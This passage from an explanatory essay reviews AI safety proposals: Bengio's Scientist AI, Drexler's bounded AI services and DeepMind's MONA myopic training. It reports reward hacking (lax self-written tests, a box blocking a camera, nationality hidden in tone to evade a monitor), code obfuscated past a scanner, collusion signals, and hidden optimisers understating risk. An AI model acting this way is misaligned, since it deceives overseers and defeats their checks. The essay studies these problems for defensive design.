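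Before the scaffold publishes the 22%, it queries the Predictor twice more, for the probability of a specified harm if the number is published and the probability if nothing is. The designers have to define the harm, which here might be a run that spreads to three other banks. The scaffold compares the two answers in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it doesn't. If publication raises the risk from 2% to 6%, the log-odds rise by 1.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the number and return "noprediction". If several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold also has to choose among them by rules that people can inspect.

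LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a more alarming example, in which a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

This arrangement assumes that silence is the safe choice, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. The assumption is doubtful for the bank, because if the newspaper usually prints a forecast for every bank and one day prints "noprediction" beside this one, its depositors may well conclude that something is wrong.

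### What training may and may not reward

Relabelling human writing doesn't stop a Predictor from learning to influence events if its training rewards influence. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, in which no model gains an advantage from the effects of its deployed outputs.

This rules out reinforcement learning from the results of published forecasts. It also limits how developers choose among checkpoints, the versions of a network saved during training, from which they usually keep the best. They can compare checkpoints on the fixed dataset, but they must not pick the one whose forecasts came true most often after publication, because a forecaster can improve that record by changing events.

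The Predictor may learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, it can estimate what depositors would do if the newspaper printed 22%, and training penalises it if this estimate differs from the Bayesian posterior. Training does not reward it when depositors stay calm or when they panic as it predicted.

Bengio and colleagues describe one way to keep the Predictor's explanations separate from its forecasts. The first part of the training objective fits explanations to the recorded data. The second part trains the network to forecast the future from those explanations, while the training program prevents forecast errors from changing them. Without this block, training could change the Predictor's inferences about the bank's bonds to reduce a forecast error. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this method satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

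The consequences of a forecast can still enter a later dataset. If depositors start a run after reading the forecast in the newspaper, the developer may record the run as an ordinary observation and train next year's Predictor on it. This does not reward this year's Predictor. But customers will ask which version has been right most often, and the developer may try several training recipes over the years and keep the one with the best public record. If so, that choice can favour Predictors that influence outcomes, as it can among oracles, even though every training run obeys the rule.

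The formal definition uses symmetry, as the 2025 definition of goal-directedness did. Training is consequence-invariant if relabelling the possible futures makes no difference to how it updates a model. The relabelling leaves the past alone and swaps only futures that the prior treats as equally likely. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has this symmetry. They require it of the training process but not of every trained Predictor, because a half-trained network will almost certainly make some mistakes that break the symmetry.

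### Steering a random walk

The main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a numbered line. Before each step, the Predictor publishes a probability that the marker will move right. If that number is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is accurate.

Suppose a Predictor forecasts 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +5, 25% whenever it is to the right, and 50% at +5 itself. Its record would be faultless, and no test of accuracy could distinguish it from a Predictor that always forecasts 50%. But in the long run the marker would spend about 78% of its time within one step of +5, because the forecasts would keep pushing it back there.

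The symmetry condition can. In this example the prior treats left and right as mirror images, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right | −z) = 1 − Q(right | z),

where z is the marker's position and Q is the forecast. If the Predictor forecasts 75% at +3, it must forecast 25% at −3. Steering to +5 would require a forecast of 75% at both positions, so a consequence-invariant Predictor can't do it. Whatever pull it exerts towards +5 on one side, it must exert an equal pull towards −5 on the other.

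The Predictor can still steer the marker to zero. A forecast of 25% at +3 and 75% at −3 satisfies the equation, and so does the same pattern everywhere else on the line. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception and also describe a version in which the line is a closed loop and a random draw shifts the marker's starting point. No position on the loop is special, so the Predictor can't steer towards any particular one.

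Most outcomes that people care about have no such mirror image. A bank's failure and its survival differ in probability and in nearly all their consequences, so swapping them would not preserve the prior. The symmetry condition may therefore do little to stop a Predictor from favouring one of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist and can be expressed as questions, but they don't analyse this. Much of the protection would have to come from the simpler rule that training contains no reward for results. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between this rule and the symmetry for future work.

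### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Even if nothing in training rewards influence, a network might become dangerous by accident. Training starts from random settings and passes through a long series of imperfect Predictors before it gets close to the posterior, if it ever does. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that any given step produces a dangerous Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail, rather than never answering any question, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit the designers set. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the exact posterior.

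Before training, some fraction of the randomly initialised networks in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions.

C_bad describes what training adds. It is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band, at any step.

The theorem is then

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof starts from the dangerous fraction of each band, which is at most R_shell before training. Training multiplies this fraction by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band. The average over the bands therefore has the same limit.

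Suppose R_shell is 10⁻¹², so that at most one random network in a trillion is dangerous in any band. If training multiplies this fraction by at most 10⁶, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by 10¹², the bound is 1, which gives no reassurance. Nobody has measured either factor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. But the theorem gives no number, and the conditions include a limit on C_bad, so the safety case depends on the separate arguments that both factors are small.

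### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 crucial replies to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

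Independence is a poor assumption for a neural network, though. The same weights produce all 10,000 estimates, so one flaw can affect every one of them. Suppose a network has never learned that publishing an answer can change anything. It would estimate the same risk of harm whether or not the scaffold released a reply, so the difference would be zero, and a guardrail with any positive threshold would let every reply through. Training should correct this flaw, because the design requires harm questions to have a minimum weight in the training objective. But if the flaw remained, it could make all 10,000 estimates wrong without 10,000 separate coincidences.

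The paper's appendix makes the argument more precise, and it is possible to see there how much depends on independence. Treat a Predictor's errors as an arrow pointing in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, of which m affect the harm. On average, a fraction m/d of the arrow's squared length lies in the harmful dimensions. The chance that this fraction reaches some larger value v is at most

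exp[−(d/2) × (v log(v/b) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − b)))], with b = m/d.

Suppose a Predictor is dangerous when 1% of its squared error lies in the harmful dimensions. With a million dimensions, 100 of them harmful, the bound is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰. If the errors are so strongly correlated that they effectively vary in only 1,000 dimensions, one of them harmful, the bound is about one in 1,100. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be far less rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises. Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to a large trained network.

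The argument for C_bad is that training contains no information about which Predictors are dangerous, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. This is the better of the two arguments. Training is very good at finding accurate networks, but the bound compares networks of similar accuracy, so that ability doesn't weaken the argument. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward can directly reinforce manipulation, but the Predictor's training lacks that obvious signal.

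But training also tends to favour some networks over others that are equally accurate, for instance because they are easier to reach in small steps. If the networks it favours contain a general-purpose planner, a larger share of them may be dangerous than at the start. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this by taking Predictors with the same loss and checking whether quantities that guide training, such as gradients, help to identify the dangerous ones. If they do, C_bad may be large.

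### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem assumes that the exact posterior estimates harm well. If the dataset contains no evidence of some hazard, a perfect Predictor will rate it as unlikely and the guardrail will let it pass. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes of this kind from their guarantee.

They also have to assume that a long series of acceptable answers is acceptable as a whole. Suppose each published forecast raises the log-odds of a banking crisis by 0.01, well below the threshold of 0.5. If the increases add up, 1,000 forecasts raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A crisis that had a one-in-a-million chance would then have about a 2% chance. They suggest giving the system a total budget for risk and dividing it among the answers, but leave the details open.

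Contextualization exists only as a list of requirements, without an algorithm. Some cases look hard to classify. A bank's published reserves, for example, are both a measurement and a claim by the bank. If the pipeline marks them as fact, the Predictor can't doubt them, even when the bank has committed accounting fraud. The pipeline is supposed to treat unclear cases as communication acts, which avoids this error but leaves fewer facts to learn from. Somebody also has to decide when a scientific finding counts as fact. LawZero lists the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer as factual, whereas the technical paper generally treats published theories as claims.

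Misuse is outside the guarantee as well, and so are agents that developers build around the Predictor.

The guarantee also covers only one Predictor at a time. Two newspapers might use separate Predictors to forecast whether the same bank will fail. Each guardrail could correctly estimate that its own Predictor's forecast would do little harm alone, but publishing both on the same morning could still start a bank run.

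### Could an optimiser form inside the network?

Training might produce a network with a part that searches for outputs serving some aim, even though nobody rewarded the network for having an aim. Such a network could answer ordinary questions honestly and understate the risk only when doing so helped its aim.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the aim would have to show up as a pattern of errors. Those errors increase the training loss, the required pattern is rare, and nothing in training selects for it. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

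In 2025 they gave a further reason, based on simplicity. Their prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a good Predictor has to forecast people who plan, such as bank managers and fraudsters, and so needs some way of working out plans anyway. Redirecting that machinery to a new purpose might not take many extra bits. The argument also covers only the theories the system considers, and an optimiser could form in the weights of the network that evaluates them.

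The reply about the missing reward is stronger, because it gives a reason to expect fewer hidden aims than in systems trained on results. It doesn't show that there will be none, and it depends on the same estimates of rarity as the theorem.

An optimiser might also leave no trace in the explanations. Researchers call the general problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally "eliciting latent knowledge". The design helps by using the Explainer's statements in the calculation, so a nice-sounding explanation that doesn't support its conclusion will tend to increase the loss. But this only helps with knowledge that the system can put into words. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could hold other information in a form that never appears in its explanations, and they rely on the bound to cover that case.

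### Could "true" come to mean "widely said"?

Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the training data would be communication acts. The Predictor would be trained on thousands of records of people saying that a bank is sound and very few direct observations of whether it is. It might learn to treat "the bank is sound" as meaning "people like to say that the bank is sound". Its answers would then still imitate what people say, though they would be labeled differently.

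Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must always include the truth of a claim among its possible causes, so training gives the Predictor practice in estimating truth even when no record shows whether the claim is true. They also expect the truth to be the simplest explanation. If a bank is weak, that one fact can explain an auditor's warning, a fall in the bank's share price and a nervous email from its treasurer. Explaining each separately would take more words and predict less.

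This argument is persuasive where people make different mistakes, but much less so where they all make the same one. For much of the twentieth century, medical textbooks attributed stomach ulcers to stress and acid, before researchers found that a bacterium causes many of them. The hypothesis "doctors believe that stress causes ulcers" would have explained those textbooks at least as well as "stress causes ulcers", and just as briefly. Only evidence from patients could distinguish the two hypotheses, and the Predictor would need enough of it, correctly labelled as observation. The risk of imitation is therefore greatest on questions where the experts agree and are wrong, which is also where an independent adviser would be most valuable.

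Bengio and colleagues describe their claims here as assumptions that need testing. They suggest asking the Predictor pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a claim or its truth, and checking that its answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. These tests could catch a Predictor that always confuses a claim with its truth, but they would be less likely to catch a shared human error, because a mistaken belief can also be consistent in every language.

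### Can anyone compute the posterior?

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over all theories of the world, so the network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues assume that the approximation gets steadily closer with more training, but they do not prove that any practical procedure would achieve this.

Their 2025 plan compares training to searching a landscape for mountains, which represent good theories, with only an altimeter. The network can learn where other mountains are likely to be, but there is no way to be sure it has found them all. It could therefore assign very high confidence to the best theory it has found and miss a better one.

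On safety, they reply that limited computing power gives the Predictor no reason to steer anything. That seems right. A crude estimate of the bank's risk may be wrong, but the error doesn't serve a goal, and the scaffold can use wider safety margins or withhold more answers when the estimate is uncertain.

Bengio and colleagues' reply about accuracy is less comforting, because it covers only typical questions. They define a failure of caution as a case in which the Predictor is much surer of a statement than the posterior is. For example, it might assign a probability above 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%. Under their assumption, such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions people normally ask. However, someone trying to get past the guardrail could try thousands of odd questions until the Predictor is confidently wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover such attacks.

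### Outside critics

The blog post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* criticises the 2025 plan because the answer to a question such as how to cure cancer could be a plan that includes building an AI agent. This objection applies less directly to the Predictor in the 2026 paper, which outputs probabilities rather than plans. It still has force, though, because a scaffold could generate thousands of plans and use the Predictor to find the one most likely to succeed, which might well involve an agent. The guardrail would then have to detect the danger.

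The post also argues that a system can't learn causes without acting. When two things occur together, observation alone often can't show whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. But Scientist AI would not be limited to passive observation, because its dataset could contain medical trials and other experiments in which people deliberately changed something. A commenter on the post adds that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly.

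Under the 2025 plan, the system would also suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between its leading theories. People would carry them out, and the results would go into the next dataset. For example, if two theories differ on whether a drug works through the liver, the system should suggest a trial for which they predict different results. The critic has a stronger case in expecting this to be slower than letting an AI explore for itself, which could affect whether such a predictor can match agents in ability.

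*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues from cryptographic assumptions that outside filters, including Scientist AI, can't be relied on to catch every dangerous input or output of another AI.

### No published test of a Predictor

As of early December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Predictor. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, still describe Scientist AI as a set of design requirements and report no experiments on it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating Scientist AI's core components. LawZero has also published research on whether ordinary language models notice random disturbances to their internal activity, an ability that might help them tell training from use. This research is relevant to AI safety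 in general but doesn't test the Predictor.

The 2025 plan was to begin by fine-tuning an existing language model to explain what might go wrong with a request. The full system would come later and be trained from scratch, because a model that has already learned to imitate people may keep some of their drives. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues repeated that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model. But they thought researchers could get useful evidence by training an existing model further on contextualized data with the new objective, then testing whether it became safer and reasoned more accurately.

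Testing the theorem's assumptions would be harder. The paper suggests training many Predictors from different random starts, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. If researchers found many in one group, that would show that R_shell is not small. If they found none among 1,000, the result would be consistent with an R_shell of either 10⁻¹² or 10⁻⁴.

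## Building general ability out of bounded services

Scientist AI is an attempt to keep aims out of a single very capable model. Eric Drexler (2018), an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, instead proposed spreading the ability over many systems, first in the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* and then in a long technical report in 2019. Each system would provide a service, meaning a task it finishes in a limited time with limited resources. Drexler objects to the assumption that very high general ability has to belong to one agent that runs everything. He doesn't object to agents as such, and counts self-driving cars among the useful ones.

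Drexler calls the alternative "comprehensive AI services." Its generality comes from a service that develops new services. If no existing system can predict how a vaccine spoils in a hot lorry, people ask the development service to build one that can. The collection can therefore keep taking on new tasks, though no single service can do them all. His example of one service is a translation system that contains all knowledge of history and chemistry because this improves its translations. It takes in text and returns text, and he sees no reason to call it an agent, however broad its knowledge.

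Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Developers can separate the two in software by training a model, freezing it and then deploying it.

A later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, arranges the services into a workflow modelled on large human organisations. Such organisations have put people on the Moon, although no single person understood the whole project. Anthropic's model Claude condensed the synthesis from a series of 27 articles by Drexler, who then edited it.

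### A vaccine plant, step by step

Suppose a health ministry wants a plant that can make 50 million doses a year, and has three years and $400 million to build it.

Several planning models receive the ministry's brief and two days of computing time. One proposes a large building with steel tanks, another proposes a smaller one with disposable plastic tanks, and a third proposes converting a disused brewery. Each model's task ends when it delivers a document. Its aims are limited mainly in scope and time, since it has no money to spend, no role in the construction and only two days to run.

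Other models then look for faults. One finds that a single factory makes all the disposable tanks, and another that the brewery floods. Separating planners from critics is the limit at this stage. The critics' task is to find flaws, so helping a bad plan through does not serve it. Collusion would require planners and critics to work together towards a goal nobody gave them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* relies on their opposed roles, different training and restricted communication to make this difficult.

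Officials choose the plan, while other models explain the trade-offs. The officials might ask for three versions of the brewery plan that balance cost against delay differently. Drexler expects people in charge to insist on making the choice themselves, because they won't want to give up power or have a system guess what they want. Human choice also means that no model's ranking takes effect by itself.

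Separate systems then each carry out part of the chosen plan. A purchasing agent buys tanks from a list of approved suppliers, with a $12 million budget and a September deadline. It can't hire anyone or change the design. Another system lays out the pipes, and a third schedules the builders. These systems are agents, but a fixed budget, narrow authority and an end date limit what each can do.

Finally, monitoring systems compare the work with the plan and report to the officials, who can revise the plan. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that the problem of getting AI to accept correction doesn't arise if the plan includes arrangements for changing it. This is true of the project as written, but whether the purchasing agent will let the officials cancel its order depends on what it learned in training.

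### What a deadline does

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* also claims that bounded tasks don't produce instrumental goals, because finishing on time and on budget means using fewer resources. Whether this claim holds depends on how the task is scored.

Suppose each supplier has a 90% chance of delivering a tank on time, and suppliers fail independently. If the purchasing agent orders the same tank from k suppliers, the chance that at least one arrives on time is 1 − 0.1ᵏ, which rises with every order. An agent that cares only about the deadline would spend everything it could get. Now let a punctual tank be worth $10 million and each order cost $2 million. The net value in millions is

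10(1 − 0.1ᵏ) − 2k,

which is 7 for one order and 5.9 for two, so the agent stops at one.

The price restrains the agent only from taking things it has to pay for. It might get wider authority for free, along with a way to stop the officials from switching it off before September. Bounded tasks still weaken such instrumental goals, though they don't eliminate them, because an agent whose task ends in September has much less use for power than one that cares about the plant's output forever.

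A bigger gap separates the job the ministry describes from the aims a network learns. If the developer rewards a planning model whenever a plant built to its plan opens on time, the model can acquire an aim, as the traffic planner did when its supplier retrained it on journey times. Although the model works for only two days at a time, its reward depends on what happens over the next three years.

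### Rewarding one step at a time

Myopic training removes that dependence by rewarding each step without counting what it leads to later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, developed a version called *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It suits systems meant to pursue only their current task, though they didn't design it for Drexler's workflow.

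Their target is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through behaviour that its designers would not want. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn the score together and would not earn it separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because it adjusts the system's choice at step i to maximise

rᵢ + E[rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T],

the reward for this step plus the expected rewards for all later ones. MONA maximises

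rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a panel of experts, but must judge the step without seeing what it leads to. The system can then still learn to lay the groundwork for later steps, as long as the overseer can see the point of it.

Suppose one system writes the acceptance tests for the vaccine plant's air filters and then chooses the filters. The overseer can't tell strict tests from lax ones and scores either set 0.8. The chosen filters later score 0.6 under strict tests and 1.0 under lax tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, getting 1.4 for strict tests and 1.8 for lax ones, so it teaches the system to write lax tests. MONA compares only the overseer's scores for the tests, which are both 0.8, so it gives the system no incentive to write lax tests even though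 the overseer never noticed the problem. It gives no incentive to write strict tests either, so the overseer still has to recognise good tests if the ministry wants the system to learn to write them.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. A system trained with MONA has an incentive to control the result and rewards of the current step, but not those of later steps. The current rewards include the overseer's approval, so the system still gains by making its work look better than it is. Bengio's Predictor is supposed to have no stake in any outcome, including its overseer's approval.

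The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. It is strongest when overseers ask whether a step would help them finish the job themselves. They can be more permissive and ask whether it would help the AI finish, or let a prediction market answer that question. Traders may then reward a trick because they foresee that it will work. The most permissive option is to run the whole project, observe the result and score the first step by it, which is a return to ordinary reinforcement learning.

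### Tests on code, loans and boxes

In all three of their test environments, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning led to multi-step hacks and MONA did not, though both methods received the same rewards.

In the coding experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem, and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write one easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as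 a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

In the loan test, the model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

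The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit. Its summaries almost never set off the monitor that checked for nationality, but they described an English applicant more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant with identical finances. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

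The monitor was not the reason for the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third test uses a grid of 16 squares, on which a system is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the round when it detects a box going in, but the system can hack the test by blocking the camera with a box and then scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by the independent researcher Heath (2026), reports the final figures from the original team's released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the hack 91.5% of the time, while MONA never produced it and led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started one experiment with a system that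 always hacked, and training with MONA removed the behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't merely keep the system from discovering the hack.

The tests are small, and the researchers chose them because a hack was available. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, far fewer than a three-year construction project would have.

### What the method gives up

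MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. In the coding test this helped, because the extra reward came from cheating. But a system can also earn extra reward through a good idea that nobody else understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would have marked it down and MONA would probably never have learned it. The ministry could likewise miss a strange tank design that doubles output.

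MONA can still do better than its overseer. Suppose an engineer rates every possible step by how well they could finish the project from there. A system that always takes the best-rated step will do at least as well as the engineer working alone. It can do better because the engineer may recognise the best of 50 pipe layouts even if they could never have invented it.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems, because developers could probably still catch and fix reward hacking in other ways. That advice looks weaker now. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, sometimes after explicit instructions not to. But one of the tricks it describes, writing the expected answers straight into the program, takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't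 prevent it.

Developers have adopted one part of the method, feedback on individual steps, for other reasons. A single reward at the end of a long task gives a model little information about which steps helped, so *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats step-level feedback as a central problem in training them. This feedback doesn't make training myopic, though. Ordinary reinforcement learning in the MONA experiments also rewarded each step, and it led to reward hacking because later rewards still influenced earlier choices.

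Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect overseer of the box-pushing test with a learned one, which is closer to what a real developer would have. Two simple classifiers estimated whether an action was part of the intended behaviour or a hack, and the difference between their estimates became the reward. The best run showed no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained that system for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. A system that rarely finishes the task has little chance to cheat at it, so the result is weak evidence on whether learned overseers are safe, though it does show that a usable one is hard to build with few resources.

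### One agent might do it better

A single agent running the vaccine project would remember why the cold room is next to the loading bay. It would lose no information in handovers between systems, and it would not have to wait for officials, whose time is expensive.

In 2018, Drexler answered by asking what such an agent would be trained to do. He could not think of one reward that would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots, and he thought people could treat these tasks as separate services. Language models have weakened this argument, since one network now handles chemistry and Greek quite well. Drexler has since conceded that a single system can have broad ability and that somebody will probably build general agents.

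But broad knowledge is different from a lasting aim. The ministry could use one model as planner, critic and purchaser in separate sessions, with no memory carried over.

Speed is a harder problem. Drexler used war as his test case and suggested that fast systems could handle tactics while people chose among strategic options, because strategy unfolds relatively slowly. This is convincing for a vaccine plant, which can wait a week for a decision, but less so for a cyberattack in which the important choices must be made within minutes and a side that waits for people may lose.

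### The whole may have an aim that no part has

The ministry, its models and its contractors together work to get the plant running and overcome obstacles along the way, much as an agent would. Drexler accepts that organisations behave this way and wants people to set their direction. But the whole system could drift towards something nobody chose. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that competing planners, critics and monitors make the result trustworthy even if individual parts are not.

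This reply depends heavily on the parts failing independently. If a critic misses a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time, three independent critics all miss it 0.1% of the time, but three copies of the same model may all miss it 10% of the time. Using one model in every role can therefore save the ministry money, but it loses much of the benefit of having critics.

Another loan experiment shows that separating roles can fail even without collusion. Farquhar and colleagues had one model write the summary and a second, frozen model make the decision, and they rewarded the writer based on that decision. The writer learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to it, although nobody had trained the second model to cooperate. In the vaccine project, a planner rewarded when the officials choose its plan could likewise learn to exploit the critics' blind spots. Separating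 the roles therefore helps only if the planner's training doesn't reward it for what the other roles do next.

The evidence on deliberate collusion is thinner. Farquhar and colleagues also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, where both would profit by taking turns to win at low prices. The agents tried secret signals, such as an opening bid of 0.0001 from the one prepared to pay more. They never settled into a stable arrangement, which the researchers attributed to problems with the training setup. The experiment shows that agents can discover ways to collude, but not how often they would keep using them.

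People can also build a separate evaluator that is hard for the other models to influence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes one for long-running agents that relies on signals from external systems and ignores the agents' own text. At the plant, such an evaluator would read the flow meters instead of the contractor's progress report. Using it is compatible with MONA as long as the readings go to the officials and are never used to reward the planner.

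### "Earn money" has no end date

Some of the most attractive tasks are hard to bound. Once the plant opens, for example, its owner may want it to make as much money as possible, without having to specify how.

Drexler warned in 2018 that a money-maximising system with free access to the internet and no checks could lead to "nasty scenarios". He would divide the work into tasks with limits, so that the lasting aim belongs to the owner. Each quarter, for example, a planner could propose production levels and prices, the owner could choose among them, and other systems could carry out the choice within a budget.

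Farquhar and colleagues consider an agent trained to make a profit using a computer. The agent discovers that it can send ransomware, but a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary reinforcement learning might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would not, because compressing the code doesn't look any more useful to an overseer, even one who has never thought about compression. But if the overseer approves sending the ransomware because it looks like a clever sales campaign, MONA will reinforce sending it.

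Quarterly planning works if the owner wants to stay involved. An owner who would rather just collect the profits will get more from an open-ended agent, and nothing in the architecture prevents them from using one. Drexler's broader reply is about incentives. For example, he thinks AI could create enough wealth to make racing for a larger share less attractive.

### Approving plans that nobody understands

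Karnofsky's critics objected that people would follow big plans without really understanding them, and the same objection applies here. The complete design for the vaccine plant might run to 4,000 pages, and the officials might read only a 20-page summary.

Drexler proposes giving the officials more AI help. Rival planners have a reason to expose each other's weaknesses, and better critics can find subtler faults. This should catch many errors that the officials would miss alone. But the officials must still decide which critic to believe, and the loan experiment shows that a summary's tone can influence a decision even when all its facts are correct.

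MONA instead trains a system to take only steps whose value the overseer can see. This works only if the steps are small enough to judge. A pipe layout for one room may be small enough, but a 4,000-page design is not, because a planner could hide a great deal inside it. Smaller steps mean more reviews and fewer surprising improvements. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but they can't say how small that would be for a system far more capable than people.

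### Agent teams in 2026

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, treats large groups of cooperating AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to a system more capable than large human organisations. The others are larger models, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves its successors. The paper supports Drexler's claim that very high ability could come from many systems working together. But Drexler also sees the division of labour as a means of control, while the paper presents it as a source of ability.

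Some of the work they cite looks much like Drexler's workflow. In one project, several agents propose new uses for existing drugs and a tournament compares their hypotheses, so proposing and judging are separate. In another, AI finds security flaws in the Linux operating system, checks them and drafts repairs. A drafted repair is still a proposal that a person can refuse. But a tournament or a long chain of agents can run without a human choice in the middle, and an operator can remove that step without redesigning the models.

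Growth in computing power may push operators to leave most oversight to AI models. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the past decade's trends continue for another ten years, the effective computing power available for AI will grow 10-billion-fold. For every copy of a model running today, there could then be more copies than there are people. Officials could still choose between complete plans for a vaccine plant, but they could review only a tiny fraction of the steps, and other models would have to do nearly all the criticism and monitoring.

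## Tutors and mediators, and how much influence advice carries

Officials choosing a vaccine plant need enough engineering knowledge to recognise a bad plan, and they could lose it if AI does all the engineering for them. Designers of AI tutors try to prevent this kind of loss. A tutor must leave the student able to find the next answer alone, while an ordinary chatbot only has to provide the answer. AI mediators help people who disagree find a position they can share.

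Tutors and mediators, unlike oracles, must change people's minds to succeed. An oracle's forecast may change how depositors behave, but only as a side effect. The amount and kind of influence that tutors and mediators have therefore matter a great deal.

### Marks with the tutor and without it

Suppose a student is stuck on 5/6 − 1/3. A plain chatbot answers 1/2. A tutor might ask what the student has tried, hint that the fractions need the same denominator, and let the student finish. On later problems it would offer less and less help, until it only marked the answers.

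*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes a trial that compared a plain chatbot with a guarded tutor among nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with only books and notes. Others also had either a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 or a guarded version of it. The guarded version's prompt contained the solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and it instructed the model to give hints without revealing the answer.

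*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper on the same trial, estimates effects after adjusting for students' earlier grades and other differences. The marks below, out of 100, are derived from those estimates.

| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

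The plain chatbot raised practice marks by almost half and lowered exam marks by about a sixth. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was students using the chatbot as a crutch. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when asked "What is the answer?", the students' most common message. But its errors of logic, which were much more common than its errors in arithmetic, had no clear effect on students' marks on the matching exam questions.

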